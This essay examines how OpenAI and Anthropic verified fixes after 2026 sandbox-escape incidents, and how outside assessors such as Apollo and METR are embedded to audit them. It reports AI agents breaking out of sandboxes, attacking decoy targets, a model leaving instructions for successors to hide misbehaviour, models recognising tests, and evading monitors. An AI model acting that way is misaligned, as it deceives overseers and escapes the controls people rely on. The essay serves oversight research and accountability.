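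The pause was short for so much repair work. OpenAI said it lasted 11 days, but that count starts from the incident, and the company decided on the wider pause some time later.

One of the flaws OpenAI's agents found was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Its developers had corrected the underlying mistake in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they did not release a new version then, so users still had the old one. An auditor who looked only at the source code would have closed the finding months too early.

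### The METR and Redwood pilot

While OpenAI was making its first repairs, two outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked inside the company in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, as CNA reported when the results came out on 22 October. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. The researchers could read internal code and documents and question some technical staff. They worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

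The researchers found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a short summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so. METR and Redwood expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this. OpenAI may well have done so, since it had a detailed list of the flaws and a strong reason to fix them. But an internal auditor following the IIA's Standards would be expected to check serious findings like these before closing them. OpenAI's statement also covers only the flaws that affected production safeguards.

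Ten weeks passed between the end of the pilot and the publication of the summary, which was probably long enough for the same two researchers to return and retest each flaw in their report. They would have needed to test the current system, because they had assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July and OpenAI was already expanding it while they were there. Their public summary could then have given the number of findings they had confirmed as fixed and the number still open, which would be of little use to an attacker.

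On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards from training to release. It covers sandboxing, alignment tests, monitoring and software that blocks dangerous actions, but it is still the developer's description of its own controls. OpenAI also cited its stronger safeguards in its reply to California's lawsuit that month, so a court may eventually want to know how well they work.

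### How to confirm a fix

Confirming a fix starts with reproducing the fault, because a clean result means little if the test could not have caught it. OpenAI did this before it released Astra. It placed decoy targets around the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment, with its safeguards set to monitor but not intervene. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in July, went after the decoys in 56 percent of the tests. The experimental model behind the rest was locked away and could not be tested.

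The tester then repeats the same test, changing only the fix. OpenAI changed the model instead, and Astra never went after the decoys. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol on these tasks, but it provides no evidence about the new network controls, which OpenAI could have tested by running Sol again with them in place.

The next step is to test variants of the fault, including other tasks, other models and other ways out of the training environment. The decoy test used hacking tasks, but the September model was doing a search task. A tester who had tried to reach the internet from every kind of training environment would have been more likely to find that gap first.

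A fix can also stop working. OpenAI already repeats old tests for jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) to check that its defences still cover them. A company could similarly retest containment after every significant change to the network, and again after a fixed period such as three months.

The independent person who closes the finding does not have to run every test, but should choose some of them and see the raw results. In August and again in October, OpenAI fixed the problem, tested the fix and decided to restart. An internal auditor with authority from the board could have made the restart decision separately, even if outsiders had no access.

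### How many clean runs are enough?

OpenAI did not say how many decoy tests Astra passed, and that number determines how low a fault rate the tests can support. If a fault occurs independently in a proportion *p* of runs, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below *p*, a tester needs that chance to be at most 5 percent, which requires *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

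| Claim about the fault | Clean runs needed | Faults in 20,000 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 56% of runs | 4 | 11,200 |
| Below 10% | 29 | 2,000 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 200 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 20 |
| Below 0.005% | 59,914 | 1 |

Four clean tests would be enough to show that Astra goes after the decoys less often than Sol. Showing that it does so in under 1 percent of runs would take 299 clean tests, and showing under 0.1 percent would take 2,995. Even a rate just under 0.1 percent is not very reassuring for a company that launches tens of thousands of agents in one test, as OpenAI did in July. If a run goes wrong and the company makes another repair, the count has to start again, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

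The calculation also assumes the runs are independent. The July agents shared what they learned on a message board, so 1,200 of them were in some ways closer to one large run than to 1,200 separate ones.

A bigger problem is that a model may recognise the test. If it behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested, 2,995 clean runs don't show how it behaves elsewhere, and another 10,000 wouldn't either. The worry is realistic because the agents in July had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and the September model guessed which benchmark its task came from. A tester can reduce the problem by making tests closely resemble real work, or by measuring behaviour in real work where a safeguard would block any harm.

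Changed conditions cause a similar problem. Clean runs from August are evidence about the model, tools and network as they were in August. A model in training changes continually, and one edit to a network setting can open a route that did not exist during the test.

A tester checking containment can avoid some of this arithmetic by telling the model to escape. She can then find out whether an attempt would succeed without waiting for a rare one. The number of different routes she tries matters more than the number of runs. OpenAI's agents did this kind of work in September, and the method would have allowed an outside assessor to choose the routes.

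### Anthropic's measures in August

Anthropic set out its own corrective actions on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), after the incidents it had disclosed in July. It admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Besides pausing outside tests and building software to block escapes, it moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger sandboxes. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still awaiting human review.

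It then looked for other cases of the same fault by running automated monitors over the transcripts of recent internal evaluations. The monitors found no model that had broken out of Anthropic's sandbox to reach outside resources it should not have. They did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a compromise of outside systems. Anthropic was still correcting the misconfigurations at the end of August.

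Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. Testers should also confirm that every task is solvable, which would deal with the impossible tasks that contributed to OpenAI's incident. Sealing the environment would not have been an option in one UK AI Security Institute case, because the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access before the model took unauthorised actions. Clear limits in the instructions and live monitoring, which Anthropic also wants, are more relevant there.

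Anthropic published a training experiment on root causes, which OpenAI had not done. It trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model behaved less badly before that training, as did several of Anthropic's public models. This is fairly strong evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, although another AI model simulated the results of every action, and the trained model might have made different choices on real systems. Anthropic does not claim that cheating in training was the only cause of its incidents.

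The company had already tried to remove such environments. In April it froze changes to them for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent for problems, and required staff to re-certify each repaired one before using it again. Yet in some cases human reviewers dismissed the monitors' warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. An internal auditor could check a sample of dismissed warnings with little effort, and unlike training staff, she would have no reason to want an environment back in use quickly.

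Anthropic uses a different version of its software in training environments than in evaluations, because it did not want to encourage models to evade the monitoring. If a model learns to avoid detection, it triggers fewer alerts and the fix appears to have worked. Confirming this fix would therefore require a second way of finding escapes, such as network records not used in training.

At the end of August, METR's outside review of the incidents was still only planned. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident, and it is unclear whether it happened before or after the August measures. If it happened before, the company may have found it by searching its records more thoroughly. If it happened after, Anthropic would have to explain which of the new measures were in place and why they did not stop it.

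## Outside assessors embedded at OpenAI and Anthropic

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decided for themselves whether their fixes worked. An embedded assessor could take over part of that job. Many safety researchers, including some at Apollo Research, think permanent outside observers could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. That is hard to know, because OpenAI's own staff saw warnings in May and June. An outsider would have needed to understand the warnings better or report them to someone more willing to listen.

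### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up. He also committed Anthropic to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would follow. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Altman promising "employee-like access" to internal systems. Anthropic uses the same phrase, but some commentators write "employee-level access", which sounds firmer.

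Neither phrase specifies what an assessor may access, since employees do not all have the same access. In October, METR offered a more useful standard, quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). For experiments on unreleased models, an assessor should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions. This standard would let an assessor use whatever the company's own alignment researchers use, but not read every email in the company.

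### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table combines OpenAI's descriptions, as ITPro reported them, with details from Mother Jones and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | Task | Access | Team and duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers | Six people for four months |
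| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then a test of its monitoring | Versions of the model from that run, and records of its training, tests and monitoring | No figure reported |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | No figure reported |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings, to monitor training and correct faults | "Deep access" to models and systems | No figure reported |

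METR will choose its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments, but only for one training run. Its work would not cover a fault that appeared only in a smaller run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The test of OpenAI's monitoring is also less certain than the table suggests, because the two sides had agreed to it only preliminarily.

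Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve the models, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. If Goodfire's staff help correct a training run, someone else should judge whether the correction worked.

Coverage of the agreements does not appear to mention what, if anything, OpenAI pays the four organisations. Nor does it mention a procedure for settling disputes, a rule on conflicts of interest or a cooling-off period. Unless the unpublished contracts forbid it, an assessor could take a job at OpenAI soon after judging its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues wanted cooling-off periods partly to prevent this.

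OpenAI says that some assessments need sustained work on site, while others can rely on released models or public documents. Apollo's team will work inside OpenAI, and Goodfire will embed researchers there. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI approves the individual members of some of the teams. This can protect secrets, but it also lets the company reject researchers known for asking awkward questions.

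### What Apollo may see and print

Apollo's access covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or the protection of intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

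According to Apollo's description, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and what readers can no longer judge. Press accounts are less precise about publication and leave different impressions of how much control OpenAI has over the results. Mother Jones emphasises that OpenAI has the final say over much of the investigation, while UA.News also reports the promise about unfavourable information.

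Under these terms, OpenAI can't suppress a finding because it is embarrassing, but it can remove the evidence that would persuade readers. Most details of how a company trains an unreleased model are confidential, so OpenAI could legitimately redact much of the evidence for a bad finding.

A separate rule covers what Apollo learns by talking to staff. Apollo cannot publish this information unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose this and explain how the missing attestation limits the conclusions.

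### Apollo's four claims

Apollo will examine four claims about subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions, for example by weakening the controls on future versions. The concern is based on real behaviour, since OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving instructions telling its successors to hide errors and misbehaviour from users, according to UA.News.

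To support the claim that training did not encourage subversion, Apollo would need to look for cases where a model earned a reward by disabling a control or hiding its actions. OpenAI will provide relevant code and data, the model's written reasoning where available, and the rewards it received. Apollo can also question checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. If a later checkpoint tries to avoid monitoring more often than an earlier one, something in the training between them may have encouraged it. OpenAI's records of changes to the training could help identify the cause, but Apollo could miss it by searching only the data OpenAI considers relevant.

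The claim that strong tests do not elicit subversion is harder to support, because Apollo must show that its tests were strong enough to elicit it. Apollo could first train a model to misbehave in a known way, check that the tests expose the misbehavior, and then run the same tests on OpenAI's models. The tests would also have to resemble ordinary work, because Apollo's earlier research with OpenAI found that models may behave differently when they know someone is testing them.

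OpenAI also has to support the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo could read the cases that monitoring software flagged, but these would not reveal what the software missed. A random sample of the rest would help, but even 2,995 clean sessions would only support a claim that the rate is below 0.1 percent, which could mean almost 1,000 attempts in a million sessions. Employees who noticed something odd could direct Apollo to the right sessions much faster than random sampling would.

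The fourth claim is that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. Apollo could give the monitors transcripts containing known examples of such reasoning and count how many they catch. It could also train a model to pursue a forbidden goal, give it a reason to conceal its thinking, and see whether its written reasoning still reveals the goal. The monitors might do well on the first test and fail the second, because they can only read what a model writes down.

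Apollo will work in two stages and publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on the remaining three claims. Both will list questions Apollo could not assess.

### When OpenAI declines to confirm something

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a model switched off a monitor during internal use in August, and that her team recorded it as a software bug. If true, her account might contradict the claim that models have not attempted subversion.

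Apollo would ask OpenAI to attest that the event happened. If OpenAI did, Apollo could publish the attestation, and the FTC or a court would have a specific statement to check.

If OpenAI declined an attestation, Apollo could not publish the engineer's account, but it could disclose the refusal and explain that its conclusion about internal use was weaker as a result. This notice would be less useful if Apollo could not be specific, because readers might not be able to tell whether the missing fact was serious, such as a disabled monitor, or minor, such as the date of a meeting.

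Apollo could also look for the log and, if it found the event there, publish the finding without an attestation. OpenAI might then ask Apollo to redact the log, but Apollo could still report that it had redacted evidence against the claim. However, Apollo might never get to read the log if it concerned a model or month outside the agreement.

Attestations are useful for facts that aren't recorded in any log, but the parts of Apollo's report that relied on them would be closer to the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels.

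### Whether this is employee-like access

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, and an ordinary employee would find it hard to do her job under these restrictions.

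Apollo has described its pilot as a first step. According to TecnoAndroid, Apollo says a truly independent assessment would require employee-level access, including to any relevant data and logs the developer might want to hide. As an example of why such access matters, John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety organisation, says a model may accept being switched off in a test because its developer trained it to pass that test, and only the training data would show this.

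Mowshowitz welcomes the four assessors as credible and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. But he thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, and notes that OpenAI presented them as support for its commitments under the White House accord without mentioning the pledge. The accord is much easier to satisfy because it lets the company and the assessor negotiate access.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally.

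The lack of standards is a good reason to begin with a pilot, but the risk of leaks is a better reason to exclude Slack from it. AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR is working with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and safety information would be difficult to separate from trade secrets in Slack messages. OpenAI could still let assessors search selected channels on its own devices, much as METR and Redwood read internal code on site during the summer pilot.

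### The October dismissals

Six weeks before it announced the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. At least two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak wrote that he had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In his post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too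 much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI confirmed the dismissals on 1 October and said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). In a 9 October statement reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said an investigation had uncovered a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described. They said the decision was unrelated to raising safety concerns and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. The company also said it generally keeps employment matters private.

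The two sides disagree most about motive. Korbak could have broken a rule on sensitive information while believing he was doing his job, especially if the rule was unclear about what he could share with METR. Without the investigation's evidence, outsiders can't judge whether this happened. An internal auditor could check what each person shared against the written rules, then look at how OpenAI had handled similar lapses by staff who had no contact with evaluators. The auditor would need access to the personnel records and protection from the managers who made the decision.

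Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. OpenAI did sign an agreement with METR in November, though for less than METR had proposed.

### Why auditors need staff to speak freely

An auditor can ask for a document only if she knows or suspects it exists, but staff can tell her about a test nobody wrote up or an alarm everyone ignores. The team that explained why staff at Davis-Besse had missed the danger used more than 120 interviews. At OpenAI, on-call records might show that staff let the test continue in June, but the people on duty know best whether they felt able to stop it.

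If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved brings a concern to Apollo's assessors, Apollo's terms require them to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. She might reasonably worry that her manager would find out who had complained, and after the October dismissals she might keep quiet. Wang made this argument about all remaining staff, and the three wrote in their letter that former colleagues had become afraid. If staff keep quiet, Apollo may mistake the lack of complaints for evidence that nothing is wrong.

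OpenAI has a reasonable interest in knowing what leaves the company. It could protect its secrets by binding the assessors to confidentiality while letting them speak privately with any employee. It could also give staff a written rule on what they may share and promise not to punish honest mistakes. OpenAI's leaders said in October that they would be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, but employees could rely more easily on a written rule. METR proposed that month that developers allow private staff interviews, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV.

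### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems.

| | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
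| Team | Six people for four months | Six people; no end date reported |
| Scope | Four claims, for agreed models and periods | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Access | Information relevant to the four claims | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have, with three exceptions |
| Talking to staff | OpenAI approves the staff; Apollo can suggest names | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with alignment colleagues |
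| Redactions | Confidential information, including evidence | Narrowly defined categories |
| Challenging redactions | Apollo can explain their effect on its conclusions | METR can publicly question them |
| Conflicts of interest | No rule reported | Evaluators should not own Anthropic shares or depend on the company |

NDTV reports that METR's access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic can have METR remove the same three categories of information from its reports. Both accounts could be true, for example if METR learned about the architecture by accident.

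Anthropic's arrangement comes much closer to the September pledges, mainly because METR does not have to choose its questions in advance. A METR researcher who hears about a strange training result over lunch can apparently investigate it that afternoon, whereas an Apollo researcher might first have to check whether the result falls within the four claims and whether OpenAI has approved the person who mentioned it.

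Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only organisation in the highest. Evaluators in the top two tiers can publish without Anthropic's permission, but those in the middle tier get less information. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic may expand SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards.

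Publication rights were apparently hard to negotiate. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. According to NDTV, a person familiar with the talks later said that Anthropic had become more open. Anthropic's example weakens the argument that broader access is impractical, because it has similar secrets to protect.

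### What redaction costs the reader

METR's November report on AI research at Anthropic shows why the wording of a redaction clause matters. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

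METR said that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Readers could see METR's estimate and its uncertainty, but could not interpret the redacted evidence themselves.

Anthropic had a broader right to redact that report than it has under the new terms. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, said the work began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat. Reports from the embedded team should therefore include more of METR's evidence. If they don't, METR can object publicly, although it still can't reveal what Anthropic removed.

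Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation, thinks it is too early to rely on assessors' private judgement. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also make few standardised claims that an assessor could confirm or refute. A good score on an alignment test might only mean that training taught the model how to pass it.

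A financial auditor's opinion is useful to people who have not seen the accounts partly because auditors follow common rules. AI assessors have no comparable rules for judging how much a model's behaviour in tests shows about the risk of losing control. Two careful assessors could see the same records and disagree, so other researchers need enough evidence to work out why. McCandlish's worry about speeding up other developers is a good reason to withhold a training method, but a weaker reason to withhold, for example, the number of times a model evaded a monitor.

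### Size, money and ties

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Anthropic also gave METR access voluntarily and could presumably end it, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator's inspectors.

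Six people can still do much more than earlier reviewers could. METR's report on research at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks (the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks) and included about 15 interviews. The three Hugging Face investigators had at most 18 person-days on site. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will have about 100 person-weeks for their four claims. METR's team at Anthropic is the same size but has a much broader subject, so it will have to leave more unexamined.

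Small teams also use AI agents to read material they cannot read themselves, as the Hugging Face investigators did. One of the three investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details, as Mother Jones notes. Giving assessors access to every record won't help much if only an unreliable agent reads most of them.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November report but used free tokens from the company, mostly to analyse data. The Hugging Face investigators had a similar arrangement with OpenAI. Free tokens are less worrying than a fee, which an assessor could spend on salaries, but they still make the assessor's work depend on the developer. METR could reduce this dependence by analysing each developer's records with a rival's model, if the developer allowed it, or with an open model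 that runs on the developer's own computers.

METR would still need the developer to invite it back. An evaluator that loses access to the most advanced models can no longer do much of the work it is known for, even if it is well funded. Working with both OpenAI and Anthropic may help METR, because losing one developer would not end its work on unreleased models, but it also means METR's blind spots could affect what the public learns about both developers.

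OpenAI, which Goodfire will assess, considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, but Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't acquired. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire's owners could still change their minds, and a harsh public report might make OpenAI less likely to consider paying that much again.
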